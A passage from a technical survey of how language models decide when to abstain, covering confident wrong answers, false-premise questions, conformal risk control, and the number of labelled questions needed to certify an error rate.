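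On TriviaQA, the error rate falls as the score rises, almost exactly as it would if the score were calibrated. On Natural Questions, the error rate barely changes above a score of 0.75. About 35% of the answers scored above 0.75 are wrong, as are 36% of those scored above 0.85.

That second figure comes from only 25 released answers, about eight per selector, and the selectors often release the same ones. Exact-match grading also makes the figure less certain. The human review found 19 right answers on Natural Questions that it had marked wrong, and such mistakes distort the highest bands most because true errors should be rare there. The larger test, in which the selector's high scores were much less reliable on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, supports the general conclusion better.

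### Confident false answers

Models sometimes make errors with high confidence even on facts they can recall. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly both with greedy decoding and in five sampled attempts. They then asked these questions again after a short preamble. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student named Bob needs only to pass a test, and the text says that guessing is better than not answering.

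When the preamble led the model to a wrong answer, the researchers measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, or semantic entropy. They chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still had certainty above the threshold.

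With the child's preamble, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. The second result is more worrying because an answer with a probability just above 0.5 could still be close to the threshold. Certainty was no lower for wrong answers from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model than for those from the 9-billion-parameter one.

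These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, whereas a threshold depends on the error rate among confident answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 800 answers with a score of 0.95 and 200 with a score of 0.50. It makes 40 errors in the first group and 100 in the second, so 29% of its errors have high confidence. Yet with τ = 0.75, the model should give all 800 answers in the first group. A well-calibrated model can therefore produce a result between 10% and 40% when right answers are much more common than wrong ones.

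Whether these errors lie far from the threshold depends on how one estimates η. If the wrong first token has a probability of 0.9 after the preamble, repeated samples will rarely be correct, so η is at most about 0.1, far below the threshold for answering. Without the preamble, η for the same question is close to 1. A developer who estimates η with plain questions and then deploys the model in long conversations could place these errors on the wrong side of the threshold.

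Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the confident errors were noise. They measured the overlap between the sets of questions that produced these errors under the two preambles, dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. The errors are therefore repeatable, but a stable confidence score would produce some of this overlap by itself, because a question that gets a high token probability after one preamble is likely to get one after the other.

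A substantial share of the wrong answers passed the threshold whether certainty was measured by token probability, predictive entropy or agreement between samples, with agreement performing worst.

### Misconceptions and self-checking

Asking a model to check its answer might catch errors that its answer probabilities miss. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five models of up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Phalod compared the confidence derived from these log-probabilities with the model's P(True) for the chosen option. The table shows the AUC of each score (0.5 is chance).

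| Model and test | Confidence from the choice | Self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the self-check lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.364 to 0.143. Part of this large gain may come from a weak baseline. A per-token average can favour an option because of its wording, and the model may then label that option wrong when asked directly.

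TinyLlama's self-check did worse than chance at ranking its choices on TruthfulQA, with an AUC of 0.363. Raising the threshold on such a score would tend to withhold right answers and keep wrong ones.

Misconceptions may explain this, since a model that has absorbed a popular falsehood may both choose it and confirm it. But Phalod doesn't claim that the two tests isolate different kinds of error, and DeepSeek's self-check also did worse than its original confidence on ARC-Challenge. The prompt's wording also had an effect. Describing the task as an audit raised the smaller Qwen model's self-check AUC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620, slightly above the AUC of its original confidence.

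The sum of the token log-probabilities, which needs no second pass, was often a better score than the self-check on TruthfulQA. The self-check therefore has to be tested for each model and kind of question before anyone relies on it.

### Questions with no right answer

A question can also have no right answer because it leaves out necessary information or rests on a false premise. A direct answer to such a question has an η of zero, so answering is a wrong decision made as far below the threshold as possible.

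In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether answer confidence detects unanswerable questions. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters each answered a balanced sample of 240 or 300 answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. A classifier trained on two measures of answer confidence separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67, while one trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.97 to 0.99.

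A threshold on answer confidence can still filter out unanswerable questions, despite the low AUC figures. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, so the AUC mostly compares unanswerable questions with wrongly answered ones. Gemma 2 2B's average confidence, in standardised units, was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A stricter threshold would remove wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions at similar rates, while keeping a larger share of the right answers. But the system couldn't use the threshold to determine why it should abstain, which matters if it should correct the user rather than just say "I don't know".

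The high figures for internal activations are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87. It could do this because SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ in style and subject from the answerable ones. Wagner therefore ran a harder test on CREPE, whose questions all come from users of the same internet forum. Half of the 1,000 test questions had a false premise.

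| Signal for detecting a false premise | AUC across five models |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.49–0.58 |
| P(True) for the model's own answer | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 0.69–0.73 |

Here answer confidence barely distinguishes false-premise questions from sound ones. Withholding the less confident half of the answers would leave the share of false-premise questions among those answered almost unchanged. The same threshold might still remove other errors, but Wagner couldn't grade the long answers for correctness.

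Telling Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions didn't solve the problem. Under an ordinary prompt, the model challenged none of 120 false premises. With the added instruction, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. When the classifier on activations chose which questions received the instruction, the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions.

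With equal numbers of questions with and without a false premise, this raises the ratio of justified to unjustified challenges from 1.3 to 3. Wagner describes the change as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but the share that are justified rises from 56% to 75%. In CREPE as a whole, where about a quarter of questions have a false premise, that share would rise from about 30% to 50%. A justified challenge can still contain a wrong correction.

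A system can set one threshold for whether the question looks answerable and another for whether the answer looks right, and answer only when both are met. With Llama on SelfAware, two thresholds released 12 of the 16 right answers in the final test, compared with 5 for a single threshold on answer confidence, under the same limits on both kinds of error. A trained combination of the two signals released 13. Sixteen right answers are too few to rank the two thresholds against the trained combination, but the results suggest that the answerability signal is useful.

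Larger evaluations also measure abstention and correctness separately. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use one language model to judge whether a reply abstains and another to judge whether it is correct, the latter only on questions that have an answer. Their data include versions of GSM8K and GPQA adapted to test abstention. They conclude that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. A model that scores well on the original mathematics and science questions may therefore still fail to notice when a problem can't be solved.

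### Medical and scientific questions

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested open and proprietary models on multiple-choice medical questions. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more than altering the questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. The option also raised the models' measured uncertainty, so a threshold fitted to scores from prompts without it may be wrong once a developer adds it.

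Systems that abstain based on external scores can also withhold correct conclusions. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, split a scientific claim into conditions and compared each with the available evidence. For each critical condition, they took the absolute difference between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction found in any sentence. They used the largest difference as the confidence in the whole decision. They report that withholding low-confidence decisions substantially reduced risk at moderate coverage.

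This score doesn't estimate η equally well for every conclusion. When none of the evidence supports or contradicts a claim, the system correctly concludes that there isn't enough information, but its confidence is close to zero, so almost any threshold withholds that conclusion. When one critical condition has strong support and another has none, the system reaches the same conclusion with high confidence. The first conclusion is at least as well justified, yet the threshold withholds it and keeps the second. Correct conclusions withheld for this reason can have an η far above the threshold.

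### Which errors a stricter threshold removes

Raising a threshold lowers selective risk only if the newly withheld answers are wrong more often than those that remain, as they are on TriviaQA. Moving Terven and colleagues' selector from 0.65 to 0.85 would withhold about 400 more answers per 2,000 questions, 85 of them wrong and 315 right. Because 79% of these answers were right, withholding them makes sense for a user who requires 85% accuracy but is a mistake for one who requires 65%.

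Some of the remaining errors are the occasional failures that any calibrated score allows. Raising the threshold reduces these, but each further reduction withholds more right answers. Other errors have high scores although η is low, as when the model consistently gives a false answer after a misleading preamble. A threshold high enough to remove these also withholds right answers with similar scores. Even a threshold that high hardly helps with false premises like those in CREPE, because answer confidence barely distinguishes questions with false premises from sound ones.

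The error rate in the highest band of scores helps distinguish these cases. A strict threshold can work if 2% of those answers are wrong. But if 30% are wrong, as in the small sample from Natural Questions, the developer needs better calibration or a better score before raising the threshold can make the error rate low.

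## Conformal abstention: setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods set the abstention threshold by counting errors on labelled questions, so their error-rate guarantees hold for any confidence score, calibrated or not, although a poor score leaves most questions unanswered. A marginal error rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions) is easier to guarantee than a selective risk (wrong answers as a share of answers given).

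### Counting errors on 500 labelled questions

Suppose a developer shuffles a bank of exam questions, labels the model's answers to the first 500 as right or wrong, and then has the model answer the next question. These 501 questions are exchangeable, meaning every order was equally likely, so the new question is no more likely to be hard than any of the 500 in the calibration set. Independent draws from a single source are also exchangeable, but a question from June may not be exchangeable with questions from January.

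Each question has a loss of 1 if the system releases an answer and the answer is wrong, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The average loss is the marginal error rate. Conformal risk control chooses the lowest threshold τ for which

(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration questions, E is the number of wrong answers released on them at that threshold, and α is the target error rate. With n = 500 and α = 0.05, E + 1 can be at most 25.05, so the threshold may release at most 24 errors. Plain counting would allow 25, since 25/500 is 5%.

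The rule allows 24 errors on the first 500 questions instead of 25 because the developer doesn't know the label of question 501, so the rule counts that question as an error in advance. Suppose someone did know the label and set the lowest threshold that released at most 25 errors among all 501 questions. Because the order is random, the last question would have at most a 25/501 chance (4.99%) of being one of those errors. The developer's threshold releases at most 24 errors on the first 500 questions and therefore at most 25 on all 501, so it is at least as high as the threshold set with the label known. Raising a threshold never turns a loss of 0 into a loss of 1, so the developer's threshold also keeps the expected loss on the new question below 5%.

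With fewer than 19 calibration questions, the rule can't meet a 5% target even with no errors, and the system abstains on everything. The same reasoning works for any loss with a maximum of B that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious, with B replacing the added 1. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) uses this general form to put intervals around a model's predictions, for example so that predicted survival can fall steadily with the stage of a cancer.

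The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. If the scores have no ties, the true marginal error rate at the chosen threshold has a standard deviation of about one percentage point across calibration sets of 500 questions. It exceeds 5% for about 47% of these sets, and 6.7% for about one in twenty. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the threshold they chose keeps the rate below 5% can allow only 16 errors on the 500 questions instead of 24.

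### Agreement between answers as the score

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this rule to Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. For each question, the model gave its most probable answer and then ten more sampled at random. The model itself judged how many of the ten agreed with the first, and the system released the first answer if enough did.

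Two scores measured agreement among the model's answers. The match count is the number of other answers that match the first, from 0 to 10. For the expected match count, the model is asked in a single prompt how many of the ten answers agree, and its possible replies are averaged, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. This second score can take fractional values and takes less computation, but it requires access to token probabilities.

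The loss also depends on a matching function, which determines whether an answer agrees with the reference answer. On TriviaQA, the team counted an answer as right if it contained at least half the words of the reference, and this rule made no mistakes on 100 pairs checked by hand. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, answers are often long and the same rule made 13 mistakes in 100. For these puzzles, the team asked Gemini to rate the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 10 and calibrated the cut-off for a match.

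The error to control here is a false match, where the function accepts a wrong answer as right. Raising the cut-off can only reduce false matches, so conformal risk control applies again. A cut-off of 7 left 4 false matches among 100 hand-checked pairs, and (4 + 1)/(100 + 1) is just under 5%. The formula printed for this cut-off counts all non-matches, but the worked example correctly uses only false matches. The true error rate can then exceed the measured one by up to 5 points on average, so a 5% target on Temporal Sequences guarantees only that the true error rate stays below 10%.

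The table gives results with the largest calibration sets, 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The selective risks are calculated from the published averages.

| Data set | Target | Score | Coverage | Marginal error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | Expected match count | 88% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | Answer probability | 78% | 8.4% | 11% |
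| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Expected match count | 67% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Answer probability | 39% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | Expected match count | 89% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Expected match count | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Answer probability | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |

Every marginal error rate is below its target. Agreement is clearly the better score for the long answers in Temporal Sequences, but not for the short ones in TriviaQA at the 10% target. The extra error that the corrected rule adds to the count matters mainly for small calibration sets. With ten TriviaQA questions and a 10% target, plain counting on the expected match count gave a marginal error rate of 12.8%, compared with 8.9% for the corrected rule. With 800 questions, the two rates were 7.2% and 7.1%.

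A marginal target may do little for someone who receives an answer. In the two TriviaQA rows for the expected match count, tightening the target from 20% to 10% halved the marginal error rate, but the share of wrong answers among those released rose from 16% to 20%. Only about 13% of the additional answers the system withheld were wrong, compared with 20% of those it still released. The test set had just 200 questions, with about 14 errors in each of these two groups, so the rise may be due to chance. The system met the stricter target by answering fewer questions, with no sign that it became better at selecting which answers to release.

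The method using the plain match count abstained on every TriviaQA question at the 10% target. Releasing only answers on which all samples agreed would still have produced too many errors, because on some questions the model gave the same wrong answer in every sample.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested rules designed to hold with 95% confidence and found little difference from conformal risk control. That comparison looks unreliable because, on Temporal Sequences with 300 calibration questions and a 10% target, one of the rules intended to be stricter let through 11.4% errors, while plain counting let through 8.4%. An upper bound on the error rate can't be lower than the observed rate, so a rule that keeps the bound below 10% shouldn't let through more errors than plain counting does. The stricter rules were probably run with a looser target.

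### Why selective risk is harder to bound

If the system answers only 20% of the 500 calibration questions, 24 of its 100 answers can be wrong and the marginal error rate will still meet the 5% limit. Supporting a selective risk of 5% with 95% confidence would allow at most one wrong answer among the 100, even if the developer had fixed the threshold in advance.

Selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of answers released, which changes with the threshold and from one sample to another. We can remove the division by rewriting the condition. Selective risk is at most r exactly when the average of the following loss over all questions is at most zero:

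- 1 − r for a wrong answer that the system releases;
- −r for a right answer that the system releases;
- 0 for an abstention.

This loss is the negative of the reward behind Chow's rule, with τ = 1 − r. The proof for the marginal error rate does not apply to it, because that proof needs a loss that never rises with the threshold. Here the loss on a question rises from −r to 0 when a higher threshold makes the model withhold a right answer.

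*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that for some losses that can rise with the threshold, the standard rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. One repair is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. According to the paper, this is useful only for losses that almost never rise. For selective risk, it would remove the credit for every right answer, so the system would have to abstain on everything.

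*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. The first part shows that the threshold rule is stable if the loss never rises with the threshold. Stable roughly means that leaving one question out of the calibration set does not raise the loss. The second part shows that a stable rule has the guarantee. A rule for selective risk could therefore still have a guarantee if someone proved its stability another way.

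A stricter threshold may select better answers, but it also leaves fewer of them for estimating selective risk. Even with no errors, the system must release at least 59 calibration answers to show with 95% confidence that selective risk is at most 5%.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* proposed a procedure in 2017 for choosing a threshold that limits selective risk. The developer supplies labelled questions, a target risk and an acceptable probability δ that the bound fails. The procedure runs a binary search over thresholds. At each step, it counts the errors among the released answers and computes an upper bound on the true selective risk. If the bound is above the target, it tries a stricter threshold; otherwise, it tries a more lenient one. It divides δ equally among the steps, and 500 questions require nine steps. With δ = 0.05, supporting a 5% risk then requires at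 least 102 released answers even if none are wrong, compared with 59 for a single threshold fixed in advance.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that a binary search can miss the thresholds that meet the target, because selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. The developer can detect this failure because the procedure also returns the bound it reached. Checking every threshold on a fixed list avoids the problem, but δ then has to cover the whole list. With 100 thresholds, the minimum rises to 149 error-free answers.

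### Fixing the coverage instead

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the developer choose the coverage and then bound the accuracy of the answers the system gives. To answer 40% of questions with a calibration set of 500, the system sets its cut-off at the 201st most confident calibration answer. If the questions are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the chance that it answers a new question is between 40% and 40.2%. This participation guarantee needs no correctness labels, because it doesn't depend on which answers are right.

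The conditional-correctness guarantee uses Bayes' rule:

accuracy of released answers ≥ (share of right answers released × overall accuracy) / (coverage + 1/(n + 1)).

Suppose the model answers 300 of the 500 calibration questions correctly, and 180 of those correct answers are among the 201 released. After a small correction, the share of correct answers released is 180/301, which gives a bound of 89.3%. The accuracy on the released answers is 180/201, or 89.6%.

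A bound this close to the observed accuracy can't be reliable for a particular calibration set. If the true accuracy were 87%, about one calibration set in six would show an accuracy at least as high as the one observed. The weak step in the proof treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, although exchangeability makes the two equal only on average. Xu and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on simple factual questions exceeded the bound at a wide range of thresholds, but the bound is still better read as an estimate than as a finite-sample guarantee.

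Xu and colleagues also propose a new confidence score. In each layer of a language model, the MLP component, which stores much of the model's factual knowledge, updates the internal representation of the text. They measure how much this update contributes, how far it rotates the representation, and how closely the result points in the direction typical of right answers. Rotation matters because it can change which next word the model ranks first, whereas stretching the representation leaves the ranking unchanged. A small trained model combines these measurements with the token probabilities.

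With Gemma 3 4B, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than eight other scores on all six data sets. On TruthfulQA, its ROC AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for P(True), the best of the others, but on CommonsenseQA it led the next-best score by only 0.01. The main comparison favours this score because it was the only one that learned from labelled answers, and Xu and colleagues built it from 80% of each data set. The released answers were right 75% of the time on average, but the method does not guarantee that rate.

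### Separate thresholds for groups

A limit on the average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on ARC-Challenge, the school science exam. They aimed to keep selective risk, the error rate among released answers, at or below 10% with 95% confidence. Their basic method, which they call conformal risk control, differs from the rule for marginal error. For each of 100 thresholds, it uses the number of errors among the released answers to compute an upper bound on selective risk, then picks the most lenient threshold whose bound is at most 10%.

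With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B answered 85% of them with an average selective risk of 7.0%. The risk on the test half exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 random splits, although the method should allow this in only 5%. The method tries 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of tries, which is a more likely cause than the loose bound that Salem and colleagues blame. A loose bound, which they attribute to the small calibration set, would make violations rarer. Each test half also had only about 586 questions, so chance alone would push some measured risks above 10%.

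They then divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's own confidence. The calibration set contained equal numbers of each, while half the test questions were hard. This difference breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee for a single threshold no longer applies. Separate thresholds for the three groups still work, as long as the questions within each group remain exchangeable. The table shows how often selective risk exceeded 10%. In the last two columns, the groups are based on another model's confidence, so they don't depend on the score used for the threshold.

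| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds | One threshold, other model's groups | Separate thresholds, other model's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

The full method arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the root, subjects below it and levels of difficulty below those. Each group gets its own threshold. The system tries the most specific group first and moves to a broader one if the answer doesn't pass that group's threshold. To make all the limits hold at once with 95% confidence, the method divides the 5% chance of failure among the groups, so each of the five groups on ARC-Challenge gets 1%.

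Salem and colleagues calibrate each broader group only on the questions that remain after the narrower groups have released many of the easy answers. The guarantee is exact if each level of the tree has its own calibration questions. Their main experiments reuse the same questions at every level, which can add a failure probability that they estimate at under 1% on average but up to 34% in the worst case on ARC-Challenge.

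With this method, selective risk never exceeded 10% in 500 splits for Qwen or Llama, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to match the tree's coverage, it protected the worst group about as well. For Qwen, that group's risk exceeded 10% in 1% of splits with either method. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions. The tree's advantage is that it finds a safe coverage automatically, while the single threshold in this comparison had to copy it.

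The method is useful only if the model is already fairly accurate. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of answers wrong, and the system abstained on every question.

Wrong labels can weaken any of these guarantees, and their effect depends on whether they add or hide errors. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the calibration labels for Qwen, the single-threshold method became far too strict and answered only 8.5% of questions, because most flips marked right answers as errors. A matching function that accepts wrong answers hides errors, which allows a threshold that is too lenient.

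### Individual questions and answers close to the threshold

These guarantees are averages over questions, so they don't ensure that any particular answer is likely to be right. The model could confidently get every question of a rare type wrong without adding to the error count in calibration. A type that makes up one in 10,000 questions has only a 5% chance of appearing among 500 calibration questions.

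A guarantee on the average error rate also allows much higher error rates near the threshold than far above it. Suppose a system's score equals the probability η that its answer is right, and η is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table compares three ways of applying a 5% error limit when the developer knows both facts and so needs no calibration set.

| What must stay at or below 5% | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate at the threshold |
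|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal error rate | 0.68 | 32% | 16% | 32% |
| Selective risk | 0.90 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of error on each question answered | 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

With a limit on the marginal error rate, the least certain answers that the system releases are wrong almost a third of the time. With a limit on selective risk, their error rate is still twice the limit, because the safer answers bring the average down. If a user needs each answer to have at least a 95% chance of being right, then under either limit the system releases answers just above the threshold that it should withhold, even though the confidence score is perfect.

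Salem and colleagues' results show the same imbalance. With the single threshold at its usual coverage, selective risk in the worst third of questions exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of splits, depending on the model and the mix of questions. The thirds are bands of the confidence score, so the worst one is probably the band closest to the threshold. Setting a limit for each narrow band would reduce the imbalance, but each band would need its own labelled answers. Supporting a 5% limit with 95% confidence would take at least 59 answers per band, even if all of them were correct.

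## How much coverage an uncertain threshold costs

A finite set of labelled questions leaves a developer unsure exactly where the threshold should lie. Suppose the best estimate is τ, and the right value could be up to ε higher or lower. To be sure of never answering below the right value, the system must answer only when its score exceeds τ + ε. If C(t) is the share of questions with a score above t, this safety margin lowers coverage by

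C(τ) − C(τ + ε),

which is the share of questions with scores between τ and τ + ε. If the right value turns out to be τ − ε, the system has also given up the questions between τ − ε and τ, so the full loss can come from a band twice as wide.

### The questions inside the margin

Raising the threshold by the same margin can remove very little coverage or nearly all of it, depending on how many scores fall within that margin. On TriviaQA, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut coverage from about 41% to 21% with Terven and colleagues' trained selector, and from 40.2% to 0.1% with the original model's calibrated P(True).

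The original score loses more coverage because it ranks answers poorly. On a panel of 200 questions, 17% of the answers it scored above 0.75 were wrong. After calibration, the scores for answers in this group can't be much above 0.83, so they fall in a narrow band. A score that ranks answers better usually has calibrated values closer to 0 and 1, so fewer questions lie near any one threshold.

The loss in Chow's terms is smaller than the loss in coverage, because the withheld answers are those closest to the threshold. If 0.65 was the right threshold, moving the selector to 0.85 halves its coverage but lowers its average score by only about a third, from 0.077 to 0.050 points per question. The original filter loses almost all of its coverage and almost all of its score.

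Moon published a finer curve for OLMo 3 7B, with P(True) recalibrated on 2,540 labelled questions and tested on 1,000 others. The table shows how much a margin of 0.10 reduces coverage at different thresholds.

| Threshold, before and after | Coverage before | Coverage after | Points lost | Share of answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 67.8% | 47.0% | 20.8 | 31% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 47.0% | 36.4% | 10.6 | 23% |
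| 0.5 to 0.6 | 36.4% | 26.6% | 9.8 | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 26.6% | 18.2% | 8.4 | 32% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 18.2% | 8.5% | 9.7 | 53% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 7.1 | 84% |

Adding the margin to any threshold of 0.4 or higher reduces coverage by 7 to 11 points. At a strict threshold, the model already answers few questions, so a drop of that size removes most of its remaining answers.

Coverage also falls unevenly. Of the 9.7 points lost between 0.7 and 0.8, 8.2 are lost before 0.75. Moon recalibrated with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function and gives every answer on the same step the same probability. Adding a small margin to the threshold may therefore leave coverage unchanged, or it may exclude every answer on a step.

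### Certifying an error rate from released answers

The size of ε depends on how many labelled answers the developer has. Suppose the developer fixes a threshold, checks m of the answers released at that threshold, and wants 95% confidence that selective risk is below 5%. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.95^m. This is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59, so the developer needs to check at least 59 answers, even if none has an error.

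With more answers, the developer can tolerate some errors. The largest acceptable number is the largest k for which

Σ C(m, i) · 0.05^i · 0.95^(m−i), summed over i = 0 to k, is at most 0.05.

The sum is the chance that a system with a true risk of exactly 5% makes k errors or fewer. This calculation is exact if the questions are independent and come from the same source as future ones.

A developer who tests several thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes must divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among all the thresholds tested, as with the binary search. The table shows the number of errors allowed, with the observed error rate in brackets.

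| Released answers | One threshold, fixed in advance | Best of 10 thresholds | Best of 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 (2.0%) | 2 (1.0%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 500 | 16 (3.2%) | 12 (2.4%) | 10 (2.0%) |
| 2,000 | 83 (4.2%) | 75 (3.8%) | 68 (3.4%) |
| Fewest answers that can pass, with no errors | 59 | 104 | 149 |

A system whose true risk is safely under the limit can still fail a small test. With a true selective risk of 3%, it would pass a test that allows at most 4 errors in 200 answers only 28% of the time. With 500 answers it would pass about two-thirds of the time, and with 2,000 almost always.

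These counts include only released answers, so the developer has to label more questions. At 20% coverage, getting 59 released answers requires about 295 labelled questions, and getting 500 requires 2,500. Rabanser and Papernot put the sampling error on the order of √(log(1/δ)/n), where δ is the permitted chance of failure and n is the total number of evaluation questions, answered or not. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many questions. An estimate of selective risk uses only the answered questions, so at 10% coverage the error is about three times as large as at full coverage with the same n.

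A developer can avoid the correction for testing several thresholds by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The developer starts with a strict threshold, moves to a more lenient one after each pass, and stops at the first failure. This procedure selects a threshold whose true risk exceeds the limit only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The starting threshold must release enough answers to make a pass possible.

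### One risk-coverage curve, with 500 and 2,000 labels

The next calculation assumes that the selector's results on the TriviaQA panel are its true risk-coverage curve, and that a developer who labels 500 or 2,000 new questions observes the same rates, rounded to whole answers. The last two columns give the 95% upper confidence bound on selective risk, with each threshold considered separately.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Upper bound, 500 labels | Upper bound, 2,000 labels |
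|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 45.7% | 16.1% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| 0.65 | 42.3% | 14.2% | 18.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.75 | 33.5% | 10.9% | 15.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 18.8% | 7.1% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.90 | 10.3% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 0% | 34.8% | 10.5% |

With 500 labels, the bound is far higher at a threshold of 0.95 than at 0.90, even though the selector made no errors at 0.95. It would release only about seven answers at that threshold, and seven correct answers are weak evidence of a low error rate.

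The bounds give the following coverage. "Fixed order" means testing the thresholds from 0.90 downwards and stopping at the first failure, and "any of six" means choosing freely among the six thresholds using the corrected test.

| Limit on selective risk | Curve known exactly | 2,000 labels, fixed order | 2,000 labels, any of six | 500 labels, fixed order | 500 labels, any of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
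| 15% | 42.3% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 18.8% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 0% | 0% |

With a 15% limit and 500 labels, the developer gives up more than half of the coverage that the selector could safely provide. With a 5% limit, the system can't answer anything, although the curve shows that it could answer a tenth of the questions within that limit. The developer also needs more labels when the true risk is closer to the limit. At a threshold of 0.65, the true risk is 14.2%, and showing that this is below 15% would take about 12,000 labelled questions.

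The curve is only an illustration, since the point at 0.90 comes from 62 released answers with one error.

### Moon's calibration with 100, 200 and 2,540 labels

A developer who wants a good average score needs fewer labels than one who wants a certified error rate. Moon refitted the recalibration curve for OLMo 3 7B on random subsets of the labelled questions, drawing 200 subsets of each size, and applied a threshold of 0.75. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3, and an abstention earned nothing.

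| Labels used for recalibration | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| None (raw P(True)) | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | +0.023 |
| 2,540 | +0.036 |

With 100 labels, the system avoided most of the loss the raw score caused, but it still scored worse than if it had never answered. With 200, its score was positive, at about two-thirds of the score with all 2,540. The system probably lost at 100 because the curve's top step was then based on only a handful of answers. If those all happen to be right, the curve gives similar answers a probability near 1, and the system releases them at any threshold.

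The strictest threshold remained uncertain even with all 2,540 labels. At 0.9, where an error loses 9 points, it scored −0.016. Only 14 of the 1,000 answers passed, and the score is consistent with 11 right and 3 wrong. A system whose answers were 90% right would do at least that badly about 16% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the threshold was misplaced. So few answers pass this threshold that 1,000 test questions reveal little about it.

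### Abstaining wherever consistent classifiers disagree

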